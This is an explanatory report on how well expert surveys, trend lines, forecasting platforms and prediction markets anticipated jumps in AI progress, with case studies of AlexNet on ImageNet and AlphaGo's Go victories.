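# Did expert surveys, trend extrapolation and markets catch past jumps in AI progress?

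## What counts as a jump, and how forecasts are made and scored

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when computer systems will reach a given level of ability, or how well they will do on a test by a given date. Researchers answer surveys, analysts extend trend lines, experienced forecasters compete in tournaments and on websites, and traders put money on contracts or shares. Several times since 2012, AI ability has risen faster than its earlier record suggested. Judging the forecasts requires some agreement on what counts as a jump, what information was available to each method beforehand, and how to score a forecast once the outcome is known.

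A *jump*, or discontinuity, is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. A *change of slope* is a lasting rise or fall in the rate itself. A *break* is either a jump or a change of slope.

### Turning ability into a number

Researchers can't observe AI ability directly, so they give models a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and report a score such as the percentage correct. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. On a chart, this looks like a slowdown. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores and can be mistaken for progress.

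The marking rule can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, solves about 11% of problems (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step it solves 35%, at 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. An accurate chart of whole problems solved therefore shows a much larger rise than an equally accurate chart of single steps.

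Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent from small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that exact-match scores jump while the probability the model assigns to each piece of the right answer rises smoothly.

That probably explains many sudden abilities, but not all of them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the worst error on any single piece of the answer. Models trained from different random starting points to add numbers still fell into separate clusters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who similarly found that abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under a continuous metric. The all-or-nothing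 score may also be the one people care about, even if a smooth one is easier to extrapolate, because a proof with one wrong step is not a proof.

### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted a measure of suddenness that would work for ships and superconductors as well as software. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, expresses every jump in years:

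*size of jump = (new value − expected value) ÷ earlier yearly rate*

The expected value is the last record plus what the earlier rate would have added since. For example, if the record was 600 units and had been growing by two a year, the expected value five years later is 610. If a new machine reaches 800 that year, the extra 190 units would have taken 95 years at the old rate, so this is a 95-year jump. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation is done with logarithms.

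AI Impacts (2019) calculates the yearly rate as the average between the first and last points of whatever stretch a researcher judges to be the current trend. The formula subtracts the time that actually passed, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up does not count as a jump. The group calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend, rather than from a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

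*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 in the introduction and 38 in the tallies. Of the 38, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, and 15 had at least one equal to a hundred or more. The paper traces these jumps to 63 events. Ten events produced robust jumps of at least a hundred years, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. The jump from nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per weight of explosive. Five more events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends too irregular for the departure to mean much.

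So 32% of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but that is not a base rate for technology in general. The AI Impacts team looked for dramatic cases, took suggestions from the public and even searched online images for abrupt graphs, and it describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong forum post, tries to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve of them (24%) seemed to have had a big jump, and the post's rough guess is that about four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. These are one person's judgments, formed mostly from encyclopedia entries, but one would expect a lower figure from a sample that wasn't chosen for dramatic cases.

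The choice of trend curve can affect the size of a jump more than the data do. The SS *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was a jump of around 400 years of progress against a straight or exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a curve more like a hyperbola, which steepens towards infinity at a finite date, and the jump is only 11 or 13 years against that curve.

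Some jumps come from smooth progress that nobody was tracking. Aeroplanes got gradually faster from 1903, but they could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did so in 1919, it flew about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace argues that anyone watching rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

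Jumps and changes in the rate of progress also tend to happen together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, and a forecaster who treats it as a one-off will underestimate progress for years.

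The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. Neither had a ten-year jump, even with AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. But ten years is a very demanding threshold in a field as fast as AI, where one or two years of progress at once is already a lot. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months, and ten years at that rate is 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. A model that multiplied the time horizon by eight overnight would astonish everyone in the field, but it would count as a jump of only 21 months.

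### Where the forecasts come from

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, half the respondents estimated the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three estimates, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average reached 50%.

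The answers depend heavily on the wording. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years put it 34 years away, while those asked for the year it would reach certain probabilities put it 17 years away. The combined forecast was 2047. When asked about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like much the same thing, researchers gave 2116. These gaps make it hard to put much weight on the absolute dates. A shift between two surveys with identical wording is more informative, since the framing effects should largely cancel.

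Researchers know what their colleagues are attempting and what has quietly failed, which outsiders mostly don't. But researchers have no special training in forecasting, and a survey can't reflect anything that happens after it closes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a recurring panel of experts, ran into a version of this problem in spring 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, on a stricter version that requires 80% success. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

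**Trend extrapolation** means choosing a type of curve, fitting it to past results and extending it. As Sarma and colleagues point out, it cannot predict a break in the trend, because it relies on whatever drove past progress continuing. The analyst also has to choose how far back to start, and after a suspected change of slope, that choice can determine the forecast.

**Superforecaster tournaments.** Superforecasters are people selected for an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. One way to qualify, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is high accuracy in an open tournament on geopolitics, so their proven skill is mostly in areas other than technology. A tournament collects their probabilities on precisely worded questions, often has them argue with each other, and pools the results. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 superforecasters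 and domain experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. The pooled median was far more accurate than the typical individual. Individuals were less accurate than two trivial rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", and even the pooled median did not beat the trend rule.

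The mix of questions explains part of this humbling result. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The result does not show that trend extrapolation outperforms when the trend breaks.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a probability and revise it at any time. The site publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. No money is at stake, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the site is not a prediction market. The median can reflect news within hours if volunteers return to update their forecasts. Questions also need checkable criteria, so a question about "human-level AI" has to use a narrower milestone. Sarma and colleagues think this makes platform dates earlier than survey dates, because a narrower milestone is easier to reach.

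**Prediction markets.** A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and people commonly read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when this is legitimate. Take a trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* and for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. At price *π* this trader buys

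*x = y(q − π) ÷ π(1 − π)*

contracts, and sells if the result is negative. Purchases equal sales only when the price equals the traders' average belief, with richer traders counting for more. Under other attitudes to risk the price drifts from that average, usually by about a percentage point if beliefs are fairly close together. The drift is worst near 0 and 1, which is unfortunate, since that is where surprising events are priced.

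Real prices have another bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket with the actual outcomes. On Kalshi, prices more than a month before the outcome were too close to 50%. After the average correction for that horizon, a 10-cent contract corresponds to a chance of about 5%. Le's categories range from sports to weather but don't include AI, so the correction for an AI contract is unknown. A bet on a distant question also locks up the trader's money, and at 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth only 68 cents today.

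**Share and bond prices.** A share price is what investors will pay now for a company's future profits, discounted for time and risk. Bond yields depend on expected inflation and economic growth. Growth matters because people who expect to be much richer in ten years want a higher return for postponing spending. Share prices and bond yields both reflect an enormous amount of money and information, and they change by the minute. But no share or bond pays out on an AI capability. A chipmaker's shares can rise because AI models improved, interest rates fell or a competitor stumbled, and anyone extracting an AI forecast has to assume who will profit and by how much. Sarma and colleagues treat corporate investment as a related signal, with large technology firms spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. They add that firms may spend out of fear of a rival, and that the biggest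 spenders often make the boldest predictions.

### Marking the forecasts

*Date error* is the number of years between the median forecast date and the actual one. If a survey gives 2035 for the first robot plumber and one arrives in 2029, the date error is six years. Measuring date error too soon can be misleading, because a forecast of 2035 can be proved too late in 2029 but can't be proved too early until 2035 has passed. A list of date errors for milestones already reached will therefore tend to make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were, unless it also includes milestones they expected by now that have not been reached.

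*Recognition lag* is the time from a break to the moment a method's published forecasts or fitted trend reflect it. If the pace of progress on a test doubles in January and a platform's median forecast first reflects the change in September, the lag is eight months. A survey that runs every two years will have an average lag of about a year, even if every respondent notices breaks immediately.

The *probability given to the outcome* is a simpler measure. For example, a forecaster might give next year's best score a 60% chance of falling below 50, a 30% chance of landing between 50 and 70, and a 10% chance of going higher. If the score turns out to be 74, the probability given to the outcome is 10%. With narrower ranges, that probability would have been lower, so comparing it across differently worded questions is risky.

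The Brier score is the usual measure for a set of yes-or-no forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a perfect score is 0.

| Invented question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass the exam? | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Will a model win the contest? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will a model prove the theorem? | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |

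The average is 0.91 ÷ 3, or about 0.30. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and this forecaster did worse only because of the theorem.

*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the squared gap alongside the absolute gap and the logarithm of the probability. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected Brier score, which uses the squared gap, by stating 70%, whereas under the absolute gap the best choice would be to state 100%. The logarithmic rule also rewards honesty, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that giving 0% to something that then happens earns minus infinity. The Brier score barely separates a forecaster who gave a surprising event 2% from one who gave it 10% (0.96 against 0.81), so it is poorly suited to settling how small a small probability should have been.

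The forecaster was not necessarily wrong about the theorem. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 10% happen about one time in ten, which can only be judged over many forecasts. If twenty independent events each have a 10% chance, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen. A single surprise is still evidence about who forecasts better, and this one raises the odds in favor of a colleague who had said 50% by a factor of five. It takes a run of surprises to show poor calibration, and even a run can mislead. Four events at 10% each have a one in 10,000 chance of all happening if they are independent, but up to a one in ten chance if a single cause drives them all. AI benchmarks are often closer to the second case, because one better training method can raise scores on many tests in the same month.

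## Deep learning wins the ImageNet contest, 2012

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, was a contest for computer programs that name the main object in a photograph. Each team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested it on at least 100,000 new ones. The program gave five guesses per photograph and made an error if none matched the official label. Five guesses are fairer than one because a photograph labeled "beagle" may also show a sofa.

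In 2010 and 2011 the leading programs used features designed by people. A standard one, SIFT, describes the directions of the edges around a point in the image. The program computed these descriptions at many points, combined them into one long list of numbers, and passed the list to a fairly simple classifier, which learned which lists went with which category. The winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto had an error rate of 16.4%. The next best of the six teams had 26.2%.

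The Toronto program, now known as AlexNet, was a deep convolutional neural network. The first layer of such a network slides small filters across the raw pixels of an image, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. Each later layer applies filters to the previous layer's output, so the patterns become larger and more complicated. The network learns its filters during training, without anyone designing them. An algorithm called backpropagation repeatedly calculates how much each connection contributed to a wrong answer and adjusts that connection slightly.

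Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with eight layers. It used a simplified artificial neuron, which made a smaller network learn six times faster, and "dropout", which switches off random neurons during training to keep the network from memorizing the photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games, which are good at doing many multiplications at once. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

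Little of the basic design was new. Researchers had trained multilayer networks with backpropagation in the 1980s, with disappointing results. The prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes this to a shortage of labeled data and computing power. From 2009, the ImageNet collection supplied the data, and Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, let programmers use graphics chips for work other than graphics.

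### How many years of progress it was worth

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. At that pace, the 2012 winner would have had an error rate of 23.4%. AlexNet's was 7.0 points lower, equal to another 2.9 years of progress at the earlier pace.

A straight line isn't a very natural choice, though. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that going from 50% errors to 49% should be easier than halving a 2% error rate, so it repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal. The three versions make nearly the same prediction for 2012 but give very different sizes for the jump, and they differ even more when extended to about 5%, the error rate of a trained human.

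| Trend through 2010 and 2011 | Expected error in 2012 | Size of the jump | Year the trend reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate falls by a fixed amount | 23.4% | 3 years | 2020 |
| Error rate falls by a fixed percentage | 23.6% | 4 years | 2029 |
| Reciprocal of error rate rises by a fixed amount | 23.8% | 6 years | 2060 |

The last column is a reconstruction, and nobody made these forecasts at the time. The actual year was 2015, when the winner had an error rate of 3.57%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The forecast date would therefore have been off by 5 to 45 years, depending on which curve the forecaster chose, and the data were not enough to show which curve was right.

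This is why AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more, and why that finding deserves little weight. Any type of curve can be fitted to two data points, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". The slope is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the 2011 winner had scored one percentage point worse, the straight-line jump would have been 6.4 years, and if it had scored one point better, 1.5 years. Changes to the contest could easily have shifted the score by that much, since the organizers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and swapped 90 more for dog breeds in 2012.

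Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, which removes the problem of changing categories. Its error rate was 17.0%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best later method with hand-designed features. If that later method counts as the 2011 state of the art, the jump equals between two and a half and five years of progress. The new categories therefore had little to do with AlexNet's lead.

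The figure should arguably be larger. The other five teams in 2012 did no better than the 2011 winner, so the older methods may have been reaching their limits, although the extra dog breeds may also have made the test harder. Spreading the 2010–2011 gain over two years instead of one halves the earlier rate and puts AlexNet about 8, 10 or 13 years ahead on the three scales. This calculation uses knowledge that nobody had before the contest, but it shows that a small change in assumptions could put AlexNet past the ten-year threshold.

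The change in the rate of progress mattered more than AlexNet's jump in 2012. The winning program of 2011 made 9% fewer errors than the 2010 winner. The reductions from 2012 to 2015 were 36%, 29%, 43% and 47%, so in relative terms errors fell more in 2014 and 2015 than in AlexNet's year. Korzekwa estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* that programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of a human beginner at this task and only three more to pass the best humans. Anyone who had treated AlexNet as a one-off gain and expected progress to return to its earlier rate would have underestimated it in each of the next three years.

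### Earlier successes in speech and on small image tests

Hsu recounts that Hinton's students first succeeded with graphics chips in speech recognition. Error rates on recorded conversation had been leveling off, but they dropped suddenly in 2011 when researchers combined deep networks with the statistical models already in use. A speech recognizer and an image classifier have little in common except the learning method, so this result should have led forecasters to think it more likely that deep networks would also do well on images.

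Even more direct evidence came in 2011, when DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Swiss laboratory trained on graphics chips, won four image-recognition contests. On a test of traffic signs, networks from the same laboratory made about half as many errors as people. But these contests used much smaller sets of images, and many vision researchers considered small tests of this kind to be toy problems. That view was reasonable because a method can do very well on road signs, which are designed to be easy to tell apart, and still fail to tell apart 120 breeds of dog.

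A forecaster in early 2012 had about a year's warning from speech recognition and small image tests, but none from the ImageNet results, because nobody had entered a deep network. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and one in 2012. The earlier winning scores came from other methods, so extrapolating them could not show what deep learning would do.

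### What the surveys asked

Surveys of AI researchers already existed, but they asked about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists the main ones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the largest of the period, which went to 549 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 responses.

| Group | Date | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
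|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference | 2009 | 21 | 2040 (passing the Turing test) |
| Winter Intelligence conference | 2011 | 35 | 2050 |
| Researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel | 2011–2012 | 37 | 2035 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2012 | 43 | 2048 |
| AGI-12 and AGI Impacts conferences | 2012 | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 2013 | 26 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 2013 | 29 | 2050 |

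Participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, were more doubtful. Of 123 respondents, 41% thought it would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. By contrast, *Timeline of AI timelines* records an August 2011 survey at the AGI-11 conference in which nearly half of 60 participants expected artificial general intelligence before 2030. Their optimism is unsurprising, because the AGI conferences attract people who are trying to build such a system.

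None of these dates can be scored against the ImageNet result, because a researcher could have expected neural networks to win in 2012 and human-level AI to arrive in 2090, or expected them to lose and human-level AI to arrive much sooner. Two questions were more relevant.

Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of approaches. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, behind cognitive science (47.9%), integrated cognitive architectures (42.0%) and algorithms from computational neuroscience (42.0%). Faster hardware got 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Repeating the question over time could have been a good way to detect the shift to deep learning, but there was no earlier round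 for comparison, and the first invitations went out a month after the ImageNet result. None of AlexNet's three main ingredients (neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets) reached 50%, which suggests that the result had not yet persuaded most respondents.

Robin Hanson, an economist, informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. Most said their subfields had covered 10% of the distance or less. Of the six who answered the question about speed, only one saw any acceleration, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* describes that expert's subfield as the slowest-moving. The question was well suited to detecting a change in the rate of progress, but the sample was tiny, and a 20-year window would hide most of the effect of one good year.

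The two AGI conference surveys are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The median forecast was 2040 in both 2009 and December 2012, two months after the AlexNet presentation. The question wording and respondents differed, so this is weak evidence, but it shows no sign that the AlexNet result changed anyone's timeline.

### Who expected neural networks to win

Andrej Karpathy, later a co-author of the contest's own paper, did make a numerical forecast about image recognition in 2011, and it was too low. He had labeled images from CIFAR-10, a small test with ten categories, and got 94% right, while the best program scored about 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he predicted that programs would struggle to go above 80% but could reach about 85–90%. His main reason was that CIFAR-10 had too few training images, and he wrote that the range depended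 on "how wrong I am" about this. By 2015 the best score was 95%, and Karpathy added a note calling the prediction "way off". The forecast had no deadline, so it has no date error, but programs passed the predicted range in less than four years.

Most vision researchers would probably have agreed with the pessimism about neural networks, though perhaps not with the number. According to the 2017 prologue, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers assumed that a network would never learn to classify natural images from labeled examples alone. The 2012 entries are also a kind of forecast, since a team that expected deep networks to win had good reason to enter one, and five of the six teams did not.

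The people who did expect success based their case on data and computing power. Ilya Sutskever, then a graduate student, believed that neural networks would perform better with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Alex Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Experiments in the AlexNet paper suggested that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips). This was an excellent forecast of the next three years, although better network designs also contributed to the improvement.

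It was not a dated forecast, however, and outsiders had a reason to discount it. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Hinton promoted neural networks for decades despite near-universal skepticism. In the 1980s the skeptics were right, at least about what the networks of the time could do. Someone who makes the same prediction for 25 years gets little credit for its timing. Thinking about computing power did not necessarily lead to early dates either. In 2005 William Bainbridge asked 26 technology experts when the computing power and scientific knowledge would exist to build a machine equivalent to the human brain. AI Impacts gives their median answer as 2085, 35 years after the latest date in the table of surveys above.

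### How quickly people adjusted

Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012. LeCun called it a turning point, but Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers weren't convinced. They reasonably asked whether other laboratories could reproduce the result and whether the method would also work for finding and outlining several objects in one picture. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) returns to a post that Karpathy published on October 22 with the subtitle "we are really, really far away". Karpathy's post discussed a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing a foot on the scale while a colleague weighs himself. Understanding the joke takes far more than naming the objects, so the post did not contradict the contest result, but it also gave no indication of how fast the field was about to move.

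In 2013, a year after AlexNet won, the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks. The number of teams also rose to 24, more than in the previous three years combined. Nine of the 18 teams in the classification event beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%, which showed that the result could be reproduced. The winner, a company called Clarifai, had an error rate of 11.7%. By 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks, and Google's entry won the classification event with 6.7%. The same Google team also won one of the contest's tracks for locating every object in a picture, which showed that the networks worked on other tasks too.

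Companies also moved early. Google bought DNNresearch, the company formed by Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The acquisition is evidence of what one well-informed buyer believed, but it provides no probability or date to score as a forecast.

Surveys took the longest to reflect the advance. Müller and Bostrom wrote that it might be worth repeating their questionnaire, but the first survey aimed mainly at machine-learning researchers was not run until 2016, four years after AlexNet and a year after programs had passed human accuracy on the ImageNet test.

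## AlphaGo beats professional Go players, 2015–2016

In Go, an ancient Chinese board game, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in early 2015 the best Go programs still lost to professionals unless given a head start of several stones. That October AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none without a head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

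### From search to neural networks

A chess program lists its possible moves, the possible replies, and so on, then scores the positions it reaches. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why this fails in Go. A chess player has about 40 moves to choose from and a Go player can have more than 250, so looking four moves ahead means checking about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Scoring is an even bigger problem. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but a single Go stone is worth little, and the outcome depends on which groups of stones eventually survive.

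Monte Carlo tree search avoids scoring positions directly. The program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random games after move A lead to a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program also builds a tree of positions. In each round it follows the tree down to a position worth testing, plays a random game from there, adds the result to the tally of every position along that path, and adds one new position to the tree. It spends most of its time on moves that have done well so far, but keeps trying some that it has barely tested.

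From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little to improve Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. A version of Monte Carlo search introduced in 2006 changed this, because many processors can work on it at once.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep neural networks. The *policy network* gives each possible move a probability, so the search can focus on a few plausible ones. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, and so serves as the scoring rule that nobody had managed to write by hand. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of skilled human players in online games, then improved it through games against itself. Even without search, the networks played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary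 processors and 176 graphics chips.

### The trend before AlphaGo

A weaker Go player can take a handicap by placing extra stones before the game starts. One amateur grade, or *dan*, is worth about one stone. Professional grades are much closer together. On computer-go.info's scale, each is worth a third of a stone, which puts a top professional (9-dan) level with a 9-dan amateur. A four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones on the same scale, so a program that beats a top professional with a four-stone handicap plays at about amateur 5.5 dan.

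The table applies this conversion to some of the best results against professionals. The game records come from computer-go.info and, for 2008, from *Computer Go UEC Cup*.

| Date | Winning program | Professional opponent | Handicap | Implied amateur dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba (4-dan) | 7 stones | 0.8 |
| Nov 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba (4-dan) | 6 stones | 1.8 |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi (6-dan) | 5 stones | 3.5 |
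| Mar 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya (9-dan) | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida (9-dan) | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda (9-dan) | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho (9-dan) | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui (2-dan) | none | at least 6.7 |
| Mar 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol (9-dan) | none | at least 9 |

Most of these are single games, and some of the professionals were past their best (Ishida was 64). But games without a handicap suggest a similar level of play. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a strong German amateur (6-dan), beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

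Programs gained almost five grades from 2008 to 2012 and then none for three years, so the forecast depends on which years it uses. A line through 2008 and 2012 reaches 9 dan in 2015. A line through 2008 and 2015 reaches it in 2020, and a line through 2012 and 2015 is flat, so it never reaches 9 dan.

The choice of unit matters just as much. Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone at about 1900, the AlphaGo that beat Fan at 3100 and the AlphaGo that beat Lee at 3700. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee suggests he was around 3460, although five games are a small sample. In a written debate with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate, a program rated 1900 in 2015 would have caught up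 with Lee in 2023.

AlphaGo's win over Lee therefore came a year later than the most optimistic of these trend lines implied, and four and seven years before the 2020 and 2023 dates. All of these dates were reconstructed afterwards, but people also made forecasts at the time.

### Predictions from before the Fan Hui result

The most famous prediction came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. When a reporter asked him in 2014 how long it would take a machine to win without a handicap, he said "maybe ten years" but added that he didn't like making predictions. His estimate was more than eight years too late if the question meant beating any professional, and about eight years too late if it meant beating a top one.

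People at DeepMind and elsewhere later said experts had thought the win was a decade away. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who reviewed the evidence between the two matches, knew of no systematic survey on the question. Other predictions were much more accurate than Coulom's.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue | about ten years | 2017 |
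| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | trend passes the best humans in four years | 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | maybe ten years | 2024 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | about a decade, if programs keep gaining one dan a year | 2024 |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who led work on a near-perfect poker program | five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

The two oldest forecasts were the most accurate. Hsu and Yamashita made theirs while Monte Carlo search was bringing rapid gains, and Coulom and Bostrom made theirs during the plateau. In the same year, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed and predicted that programs would eventually match the best humans, but gave no date. These forecasts are a small and haphazard sample, since such forecasts survive only if somebody remembers them. Bostrom's forecast also depends heavily on the scale used to measure the gap. On computer-go.info's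 scale, the best programs of 2014 were three and a half grades below a top professional, so gaining one dan a year would have closed the gap by about 2018. At that rate, his estimate of a decade implies a gap nearly three times as wide.

The plateau was already ending when Bowling gave his estimate. Programmers began trying deep neural networks for Go in late 2014. By January 2016, Facebook's darkforest program had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, had briefly reached 7 dan on a Go server.

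The most precise question was Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), which opened on December 22. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui more than two months earlier, but DeepMind kept the result secret until its paper came out on January 27, 2016. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the crowd gave a 30% chance before the announcement and 90% after it. At a constant 30% a year, the median date would be just under two years away, while Coulom's ten years corresponds to about 7% a year. The result therefore surprised the crowd far less than it must have surprised Coulom, but the crowd also had an extra year and a half of news to work with.

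The recognition lag was at most about five months, because the question closed on March 1. DeepMind's secrecy accounted for more than three of those months.

### The odds on Lee Sedol

Fan Hui was not a top professional. A post in the Go forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* gives his world ranking in mid-2016 as 539th. Lee told reporters he was confident of winning "at least this time" (AFP, *Game over?*, 2016). An AI researcher quoted on the Future of Life Institute's website (2016) thought it "quite likely" that superhuman play was within reach.

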